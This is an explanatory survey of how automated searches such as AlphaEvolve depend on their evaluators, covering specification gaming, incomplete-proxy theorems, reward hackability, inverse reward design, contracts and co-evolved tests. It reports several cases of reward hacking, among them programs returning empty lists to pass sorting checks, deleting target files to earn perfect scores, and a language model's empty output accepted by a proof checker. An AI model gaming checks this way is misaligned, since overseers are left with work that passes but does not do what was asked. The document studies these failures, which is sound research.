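# Evaluators as specifications in open-ended optimisation: refining the score alongside the solutions

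## What an evaluator is and why it becomes the specification

An evaluator is whatever scores proposed solutions during an automated search. It can be a few lines of code, a simulation, a trained model, a person, or a mixture of these. In some search systems, a large language model writes the proposed solutions, often thousands of them, and the system uses the evaluator's scores to choose which ones to build on. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood for 56 years.

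Many of the problems people bring to such systems are open-ended. *CORAL* (2026), which describes a framework for several search agents working together, uses that term for tasks where nobody knows the best solution and the search has to use the evaluator's feedback to keep finding better ones. The evaluator then stands in for the intended goal, which is what the people running the search want, whether or not they can yet state it. A measurable score used this way is a proxy. Proxies for open-ended problems tend to be incomplete, so people revise them after seeing what the search finds. It is not obvious how to tell whether a revision improves the evaluator or merely changes it.

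### The search loop

Novikov and colleagues write AlphaEvolve's loop as six lines of pseudocode. In words:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from them, together with their scores and the user's description of the problem.
3. The language model writes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, which gives a new program.
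5. The evaluator runs the new program and returns its results.
6. The program goes into the database with those results attached, and high scorers have a better chance of becoming parents later.

Each program here is a candidate, one proposed solution. In other searches a candidate might be a molecule, a proof or a paper. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, give a convenient notation for step 5. For a candidate $x$,

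$$E(x) = (s(x), a(x)),$$

where $s(x)$ is the score, a single real number, and $a(x)$ is any other feedback, such as logs or traces. After $t$ evaluations the database holds $t$ triples $(x_i, s_i, a_i)$, and when the budget runs out the search returns the candidate with the largest $s$.

The user supplies the evaluator. To find the largest graph with some property, for example, a mathematician writes a function that runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size. An evaluator may contain several scoring functions, or objectives, and AlphaEvolve can optimise more than one at a time.

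### Why the score acts as the specification

A specification states what a program must do. Someone using AlphaEvolve in effect writes two of them, a description in ordinary language that goes into the prompt and an evaluator. The description influences what the language model proposes but not which proposals survive. If a candidate that follows the description scores 0.8 and one that ignores it scores 1, the search builds on the one that ignores it. Likewise, the feedback $a(x)$ can help the model write a better edit but does not by itself keep a candidate in the search.

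These databases also favour variety, however. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which presents a related system, mentions ranking programs by diversity as well as by score. Favouring diversity keeps dissimilar candidates in the database, but it gives no information about which of them the user would want.

The specification also includes more than the code that computes the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an account of an AlphaEvolve project in algebraic geometry, ties the meaning of a result to the test set, the features available to the program, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rule. An author may have chosen several of these for convenience, without thinking of them as defining the goal. It follows, as Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, that passing is evidence that a candidate meets the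 stated constraints, and that stronger claims need other evidence.

### A sorting evaluator

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. The evaluator runs each candidate program on some test lists and scores it by the share of outputs in which no item is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list gets full marks, because an empty list has no items out of order.

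This happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution, on a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg bypassed the sorting code and returned an empty list every time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in its collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Raising the score without serving the intended goal is gaming (also called reward hacking or specification gaming).

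A correct sort would also have earned full marks, but changing the broken program to return an empty list probably takes a much shorter edit than making it sort correctly. If the evaluator also rewarded speed, the program that returns an empty list would outscore the correct one. A current language model that reads the word "sort" in its prompt would probably propose a real sort first, so a gap like this can go unnoticed for as long as correct solutions are easy to find.

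The repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A hastier repair, which only compares lengths, leaves another hole:

| Output for the input 3, 1, 3 | Check order only | Check order and length | Check order and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | pass | fail | fail |
| 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3, 1, 3 | fail | fail | fail |
| 1, 3, 3 | pass | pass | pass |

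*Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which people write specifications and a language model writes the code to meet them. The paper gives the complete definition of sorting, which uses the permutations of the input list.

### Three defects and their remedies

The missing check on the items is an omission, meaning a requirement that the evaluator leaves out but that its author would add at once on seeing a candidate that violates it. Omissions often come from expert knowledge that nobody thinks to write down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement of the problem and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens over 20 metres thick.

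Since the author will recognise the violation, the remedy is to find violations early. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes how to do this for formal specifications. For a test input with a known correct output, its system generates other outputs, some at random and some by slightly changing the correct one, and checks whether any of them also satisfies the specification. For the sorting evaluator, deleting one item from a correct output would have exposed the gap.

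In an implementation error, the author intends the right requirement, but a fault makes the evaluator measure something else. In another of the anecdotes, the evaluator scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

The empty list can also win through an implementation error. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a formal specification that was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. It required, for every number, that the number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this, because both halves of the "exactly when" are false for every number. A language model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. *A benchmark for vericoding*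 classes the specification as incomplete, but it does include the requirement that items carry over from the input. The way the conditions are grouped makes that requirement ineffective. The evaluator's author can fix faults like these by ordinary debugging, without learning anything new about what they want. This means running the evaluator on good and bad outputs with known verdicts, and keeping candidates away from the files it relies on.

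An undecided requirement is a question about what is wanted that nobody has settled, or on which the people concerned disagree. Suppose a program must sort a list of dogs by rating, and the list is already in alphabetical order by name. If two dogs have the same rating, must they stay in alphabetical order? A program can pass the order check and the items check whether or not it keeps them that way, and the author of the evaluator may never have thought about it.

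JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, left this question open for a long time. V8's *Stable Array.prototype.sort*, a note from the developers of one JavaScript engine, reports that some engines kept the order of equal items in short lists but not in longer ones, so programmers saw one behaviour in testing and another in production. The developers proposed that the language standard require equal items to keep their order. The standard now includes this requirement, and all major engines comply.

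Testing could not have produced that answer, because there was no fact to test against, but it can show that the question exists. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* searches for alternative outputs on the assumption that each input has a single right one, so on this problem it would find the second ordering. Djinnlang's verifier would also reject a comparison by rating alone, because it requires a proof that the comparison fully orders the items. In both cases, a person would still have to decide whether the second ordering is wrong. If whoever maintains the evaluator treats that ordering as a simple omission and adds a check against it, they make that choice for everybody, possibly without noticing.

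### Why good evaluators are hard to obtain

Sorting is easy to evaluate because a computer can check an answer in microseconds and people agree on nearly everything about the task. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and open-ended problems make that requirement harder to meet in several ways.

Measurement can take a lot of time or resources, and the search must repeat it for every candidate. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible for AlphaEvolve, which needs thousands of samples from the language model where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Tasks that need experiments by hand are outside its scope. People respond by measuring something easier, which introduces new gaps between the score and the goal. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano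 and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited evaluators that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete approximation.

A proxy that takes little compute is less worrying when someone can check the winning solution properly afterwards, though few open-ended problems allow large-scale testing in real use. Google used a simulator built on past workloads to search for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. The engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads held out from the search, and after deployment they measured a saving of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

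Often there is no ground truth to measure. *DUET* (2026), which trains a problem-solving agent and a grading agent together, observes that an open-ended task may have several valid outputs, and that reference answers take a lot of work to write and may still miss part of what makes an output good. The usual substitute is a judge, a language model that scores outputs, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. AlphaEvolve can optionally use one for qualities such as a program's simplicity. A judge will return a number for anything, so a score is little evidence that there was something to measure.

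An evaluator may also have to combine competing aims. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that filters a noisy signal. It should stay faithful to the signal, produce a smooth curve, react quickly, and report few false changes of trend, but smoothing more usually means reacting later. Their evaluator merges all four aims into one score, and any such merger sets how much of one aim to trade for another, such as how much delay a given gain in smoothness is worth. Often, the constant that sets this trade-off stands in for a requirement that nobody has decided.

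Some goals become clear only once there are candidate solutions to look at. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observed this among mathematicians using AlphaEvolve.

An evaluator also has to guide the search, which can conflict with accuracy. A strict pass or fail may state the goal exactly but give the search no way to rank the candidates that fail. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends partial credit (0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five) and soft penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to satisfying a constraint. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found, when trying to arrange cylinders so that they all touch, that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched. These choices are sensible, but they also reward candidates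 that nobody wants, in the hope that the search will develop them into better ones.

### What makes a new evaluator better than the old one

The sorting evaluator's author can tell that the check on items is an improvement by looking at an empty list and seeing that it is the wrong answer. The standard for judging the evaluator is therefore the author's own recognition of a wrong answer, which works here because anyone can see whether a short list has been sorted. Looking may not be enough to judge a thousand-line program or a research paper.

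Suppose an evaluator $E'$ replaces $E$. The scores from $E'$ cannot show that it is better, because a laxer evaluator gives higher scores and a harsher one gives lower scores, whatever their merits. The scores from $E$ cannot show it either, because $E$ was replaced for its faults. Choosing the evaluator that scores highest on a further function $M$ makes $M$ a proxy too, open to the same three defects, and selection exploits its gaps just as it exploited those in $E$. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues replace evaluators during the search. They concede that training an evaluator on known answers "just moves the problem one level higher". They test each new evaluator against an anchor, a fixed set of outside data such as human grades, and accept that this ties the evaluation to what the anchor can already measure.

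The worry is practical as well as logical. *DecoEvo* (2026) studies co-evolution, in which evaluators and candidates change in response to each other. One of its comparison methods coupled the scores of the two sides while improving answers to HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. At the last checkpoint its internal score was still 89.1, but the answers had passed their peak and were getting worse under HealthBench's official rubric, which stayed fixed and played no part in the optimisation. *DecoEvo* warns that internal scores from a changing rubric are not comparable between checkpoints, so the 89.1 means little in itself. The decline showed up only because there was a separate, fixed rubric. When a requirement is undecided, nobody can write such a rubric until somebody settles the question.

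Different kinds of evidence support different claims about this problem. A theorem can establish that, under certain assumptions, optimising an incomplete score must eventually damage whatever the score leaves out, but not that a real evaluator meets those assumptions. Case reports are much closer to practice, because researchers describe which part of the score they rewrote and which candidate prompted the change. However, they seldom run the old evaluator alongside the new one for comparison, and successful projects are more likely to be published. A run in which a search exploits a gap proves that the gap existed, but it is a poor guide to how common such gaps are unless somebody counted all the runs. Lehman and colleagues, for example, selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

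Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of revising an evaluator by running the same search with and without the revision. Comparing the runs requires a measure that neither search could influence, so experiments tend to use tasks with a benchmark or a stock of human grades, where the lack of a standard is least severe. Studies of people give the most direct view of undecided requirements because they can record how goals form and where experts disagree. However, these studies can be small (Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians), and a group can agree on a criterion that later proves bad.

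## Theory of optimising an incomplete score

An evaluator that leaves out one thing can lead a search to a bad result, even if it gets everything else right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain this with a model in which all the things a person values compete for limited resources. They also work out when changing the score during the search prevents the harm.

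### The incomplete-proxy theorem

The model describes a state by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. For a candidate program these might be accuracy, speed and readability. The assumptions are:

- The person's utility $U(s)$, a number for how good the state is, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible.
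- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest possible value.
- The proxy depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.

If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

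Such a state might still be acceptable, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact (ignoring the floors). Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy lowers utility to any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold.

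The theorem covers omissions and requires a trade-off between what the score includes and what it leaves out. In the sorting example, this trade-off exists only if the evaluator also rewards speed.

### A worked example

Let $a + b + c = 12$ and $U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$. The square roots give diminishing returns, and $U$ is highest at (4, 4, 4). Suppose the proxy omits $c$ and equals $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. Suppose also that the optimiser raises $a$ and $b$ together.

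| State (a, b, c) | Proxy | U | Effect of adding √c to the score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 | search still takes from c, but stops at (4, 4, 4) |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 | search stops here |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 | search goes back to (4, 4, 4), and U rises by 1.10 |

The proxy rises throughout, so it does not show where $U$ starts to fall. Increasing an attribute with value $x$ adds utility at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. At (2, 2, 8) that rate is 0.35 for $a$ and $b$ but 0.18 for $c$, so shifting some of $c$ to $a$ and $b$ raises $U$. At (4, 4, 4) all three rates are 0.25, and taking any more from $c$ lowers $U$.

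At (2, 2, 8), the old and new scores send the search in the same direction. A short trial comparing the two evaluators at that stage would show little difference, even though only one of them is correct.

Comparing the winner's score with its true value would not expose the fault either. At (6, 6, 0), the proxy and $U$ are both 4.90 because $c$ is zero. The proxy misjudges (4, 4, 4), which it scores at 4.00 instead of 6.00. An author who checks only the top candidate against outside grades could therefore miss an omission that a comparison with earlier candidates would reveal.

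Naming every attribute is not enough to prevent this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which some proxies depend on every attribute and are still catastrophic. A milder example is the proxy $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + 0.1\sqrt{c}$. Its maximum is near (5.97, 5.97, 0.06), where $U$ is 5.13, lower than at (2, 2, 8). The weight of 0.1 is an implementation error if the author meant 1, but if nobody has decided what $c$ is worth, it stands in for a missing requirement. The mathematics is the same in both cases because it takes $U$ as given.

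Rewarding a step towards the goal can also go wrong. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that gets even a small reward at an intermediate step collects the most reward by staying there, because reaching the goal is rewarded only once and then keeps the agent elsewhere for a long time. Partial credit in an evaluator also rewards intermediate steps, but the danger is probably smaller because the evaluator scores each candidate as a whole and a candidate cannot collect the credit repeatedly.

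### How far the theorem reaches

The loss in the worked example is limited because $c$ cannot go below zero. Strictly, the example illustrates the result about floors rather than the main theorem, which needs a utility function that also covers negative amounts. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem establishes harm only if floors are low enough, and real floors may not be low enough. For instance, $U$ is 4.73 at (0.5, 0.5, 11), so even a move from there to (6, 6, 0) is an improvement. Neth also points out that the compactness condition rules out every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things get.

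Neth proposes two other conditions. If every best state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor, then fully optimising the proxy doesn't reach a best state. If the starting state keeps an omitted attribute above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start, then optimisation ends in a worse state than it began. The example meets both conditions when it starts from (2, 2, 8), but only the first when it starts from (0.5, 0.5, 11). Someone deciding whether to replace a program already in use would care about the second condition, because it compares the result with the starting state.

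These results describe the long run and do not predict how much optimisation it takes before utility falls. In some models, utility never falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a proxy that differs from the goal by a random error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting for higher scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful.

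### When updating the score prevents the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the optimiser off. This doesn't help against the worst possible optimiser, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only where this allows more of what the proxy includes.

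With an efficient optimiser, updates help if the person picks the right attributes. The sensitivity of attribute $i$ is the extra utility per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Suppose the proxy contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes and values them as $U$ does, with the other attributes fixed at their current levels. Then, close enough to the current state, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in $U$. $U$ improves steadily as long as the person keeps updating the proxy before the optimiser has moved too far. The guarantee no longer holds when the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive.

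In the worked example, $a$ and $b$ are the most sensitive attributes at (2, 2, 8), so the proxy that omits $c$ is the right one to use up to (4, 4, 4). Continuing to use it after that causes the harm.

A stronger result holds when the optimiser leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex. If each proxy then contains the attributes that are currently most and least sensitive, the process converges to the best state. From (6, 6, 0), a proxy made of $a$ and $c$ leads to (3, 6, 3), where $U$ is 5.91. A proxy made of $b$ and $c$ then leads to (3, 4.5, 4.5), where $U$ is 5.97, and one made of $a$ and $b$ leads to (3.75, 3.75, 4.5), where $U$ is 5.99. This is close to the maximum of 6, even though no proxy includes all three attributes.

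This only works if the person knows a great deal. Neth objects that it requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, when the proxy was used because measuring was difficult. Also, an author often leaves out an attribute because they did not think of it, so they cannot rank its sensitivity. The updating result fits better where the author knows what is missing but cannot score it all at once.

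Neth suggests a less demanding method, which is to stop when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and begin again. This requires only judging whether things are getting better or worse, but Neth warns that even this can be hard, because the effects of optimisation may be delayed and a decline may have other causes.

A search over programs is easier in this respect. Its author can run an earlier and a later candidate on the same inputs, and a bad candidate usually does no damage until someone deploys it. If (4, 4, 4) is still in the database when the author adds $c$, rescoring the stored candidates finds it at once, but in the model the optimiser has already used up the resources.

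### Recent work on changing proxies

Some theory from 2026 treats the choice of proxy as an optimisation problem in its own right. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) looks for the proxy $\theta$ that minimises the largest error over the agents $\pi$ that might optimise it:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\pi} \left| V_{\text{true}}(\pi) - V_{\theta}(\pi) \right|.$$

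Here $V_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ is the agent's value under the real goal and $V_{\theta}(\pi)$ its value under the proxy. The paper argues that people are in effect trying to solve this problem when they retrain a reward model (a model that learns from preferences how to score outputs) over several rounds. The formula shows why a new evaluator has to be accurate on the candidates that a search will produce while optimising it, as well as on old candidates.

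*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses two levels. An outer controller sets the rewards for a solver, which does the task, and an auditor, which checks the solver's work. The solver and auditor adapt to their rewards, and the controller searches for the rewards that lead to the behaviour its owner values most.

Both approaches assume that the real goal can be measured, at least on a sample of behaviour. They concern how to use that measurement well, so they can address omissions and implementation errors that it exposes. But if a requirement is undecided, $V_{\text{true}}$ has no definite value to measure.

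*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that partly shares the real goal. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort between $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the evaluator covers only $K$. A parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour. If the evaluator does not cover a dimension with true weight $w_i$, its effective weight is only $(1 - \lambda) w_i$, so the agent tends to put too little effort into it.

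In the square-root example with $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives roughly (5.33, 5.33, 1.33) and a $U$ of 5.77, compared with 4.90 for an agent that optimises only the score. A language model that understands the task might reduce the effect of an omission in the same way, but selection would work against this because the search keeps the candidates that score best.

Wang and Huang extend their conclusion to an evaluator that examines the whole output and returns one number, arguing that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension. This does not follow, because $U$ is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing. It matters which qualities the score responds to, and a judge's score may respond to all of them but weight them wrongly.

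Wang and Huang's argument about tools is more persuasive. Ten tools bring at least ten dimensions of quality, one for the correct use of each, and up to 45 more for interactions between pairs. With 20 tools, the figures are 20 and 190. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the evaluator covers a shrinking share of these dimensions. This is a reason to expect new omissions even while an author repairs old ones. They leave a model with several periods to future work, and only conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their outputs harder to evaluate.

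### Unhackable proxies

Nobody would need to update an incomplete proxy that was safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what safety would mean here. They study agents that act over many steps, and a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

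$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which is worth at least as much as cleaning the kitchen.

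This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy score and true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so mixing a good policy with a bad one can produce any value in between. If two rewards place a third policy at different relative positions between those two, some mixture of them ranks above the third policy under one reward and below it under the other.

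The definition is strict because a single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely a search is to find that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and instead works with proxies that correlate with the true reward. Another approach is to limit the optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information someone gives about the true reward, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

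The impossibility result also depends on random mixtures, whereas a program search compares a finite number of definite candidates. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. However, the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so it is little help to an author who cannot write that reward down.

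The idea of a misordered pair is still useful for revising an evaluator. A candidate that exposes a gap forms such a pair with a better candidate that scores lower. A new evaluator should put the two in the right order, but it may still misorder many other pairs. A pair counts as misordered whether the cause is an omission or an implementation error. The definition assumes that a right order exists, which is unsettled when a requirement is undecided.

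### Treating the score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the incomplete score but use it differently. They treat a written reward as evidence about what its author wants in the settings the author had in mind. In their model, an author whose true reward has weights $w^*$ writes a proxy $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$ with probability

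$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)]\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's behaviour in that environment when it follows the proxy, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that behaviour, and $\beta$ measures how good the author is at writing rewards. An author is therefore likely to write a proxy that produces good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over what the author might really want.

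Suppose whoever wrote the sorting evaluator pictured only programs that rearrange their input. For those programs, "in order" and "in order with the same items" always give the same result, so the written check is equally good evidence that the writer meant either one. But a program that always returns an empty list is worth 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second. A search that judged each candidate by its lowest value under any plausible reading would choose a correct sort, which is worth 1 under both.

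Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The written reward covered a target, dirt and grass. The training maps contained no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. An agent that planned for the worst plausible reward entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method worked reliably when the agent had a clean signal for each type of terrain, and less well when the agent relied on a classifier trained without lava.

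The method can catch omissions, as well as implementation errors whose effects appear only outside the settings the author tested. But its caution is a serious drawback in an open-ended search, which is meant to find unfamiliar good solutions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect asking the author about uncertain cases to be more useful than avoiding them. If a requirement is undecided, asking might reveal that the author has no answer, contrary to the model's assumption that a true reward already exists.

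### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a third party decide when more is known.

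Norms and institutions outside a contract fill many of its gaps. If someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. Custom and law supply an implied term against breaking things, and the worker expects to suffer for violating it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to be able to predict what a community would judge to be wrong.

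Economists also warn against measuring whatever is easy to measure. Paying teachers by test results can lead them to put less effort into teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, adding an accurate objective to an evaluator could do harm if it draws the search further away from a quality that still has no score.

The comparison fails for searches in several places. The worker avoids the vase because she expects blame or a penalty. Candidate programs have no such expectations, and the search selects them by their scores. An implied term can take effect only if the evaluator includes it or the language model follows it when writing candidates. Language models have learned many human norms but do not always act on them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents built on these models left contingencies out of their contracts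 and broke agreements when convenient. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour, but often substantially lowered the value the agents obtained.

An evaluator is easier to revise than a contract because its author can rewrite the score without negotiating with a contractor, who could demand payment for agreeing to new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a similar problem only with AI systems that can resist changes to their rewards.

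Nearly everyone agrees about the vase, so leaving it out is an omission that a court can fill by appealing to common practice. An open-ended search may also raise questions for which no practice exists. A court or a standards body can still decide such a question, as happened when the JavaScript standard began to require that sorting keep equal items in their original order. Unlike the theorems above, the contract literature therefore allows for undecided requirements. Its results on property rights concern who should have the authority to decide what a contract leaves open, and they favour the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint value. For an evaluator, the corresponding question is who may change the score, which can be answered before anyone knows what the score should be.

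## Theory and early experiments on evolving tests together with solutions

When an evaluator is a set of tests, a second search can automate some changes to it by looking for tests that the current candidates fail. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used this idea to design sorting networks. Later researchers worked out why such searches often stall and what evolving tests would need to do to evaluate candidates accurately.

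### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network sorts a list with a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each one compares the items at two set positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to find the shortest sequence that sorts every list of a given length. For lists of 16 items, people had cut the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

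Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network had between 60 and 120 comparisons, and all started with the 32 comparisons that most of the shortest known networks share. A network's score was the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly, which a random sample of lists could approximate. The better half of the population produced the next generation. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons.

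Hillis noticed that the population settled on a few imperfect designs, and that improving them further usually meant making them worse first. He also noticed that after the first few generations almost every network could sort most of the test lists, so the results gave little information about which networks were better.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as a second population called "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, lists that exposed it spread, and networks with that weakness lost their advantage. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

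Hillis reports that evolving the tests produced consistently better and faster results, but gives only the best size for each method, not the number of runs or the spread. Evolving the tests also reduced the computation per generation, which allowed longer runs, so the improvement from 65 to 61 may not be due to harder tests alone. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but does not report those results. Simply rotating the tests might have achieved some of the same gain.

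The rule for a correct output never changed in this experiment. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so a computer can check a 16-item network completely with $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ lists. The evolving tests changed which lists each network was tested on during the search. They could therefore fix one narrow kind of omission, in which the author knows the rule but has left out the cases that reveal a violation.

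### Four ways for co-evolution to fail

Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) introduced "number games" to study the coevolution of tests and solutions in a very simple setting. A candidate is one or more numbers, and the goal is to make them all as large as possible. An observer can tell from the numbers whether the candidates are improving, but the search can use only the results of comparing candidates with tests.

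The first failure is a loss of signal. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) ran a game between a population of 25 candidates and a population of 25 tests, each a string that started as 100 zeros. Each string played five opponents from the other population, and the string with more ones won. Cartlidge made it easier for the tests to improve by having their mutations produce a one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the candidates.

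In a typical run, the tests sometimes got so far ahead that every candidate lost every comparison. All candidates then had the same score, so selection had no differences to act on, and both populations drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the tests and 50 for the candidates. One such period lasted 250 generations. When 90% of the tests' mutations produced a one, selection stopped working within 50 generations and did not recover. The same loss of signal occurs if every candidate passes every test.

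Cartlidge's remedy is to stop giving the highest reward to the hardest tests. Let $x$ be a test's number of wins divided by that of the most successful test. The test's reward is

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is highest at $x = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a test that wins three-quarters as often as the most successful one earns 1, while the most successful one earns 0.89. With this rule in place from the start, the populations stayed in contact throughout the typical runs that Cartlidge shows. In the game with the 90% bias, introducing it after they had lost contact had no effect.

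Cycling can occur when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Suppose each candidate has two numbers, and a comparison uses only the number on which the two candidates are closer, with the higher value winning. Then (3, 8) beats (6, 7) on the second number, and (4, 6) beats (3, 8) on the first. A search that always accepts the winner has moved from (6, 7) to (4, 6), which is worse on both numbers, although each step looked like an improvement. (6, 7) then beats (4, 6), which returns the search to where it started.

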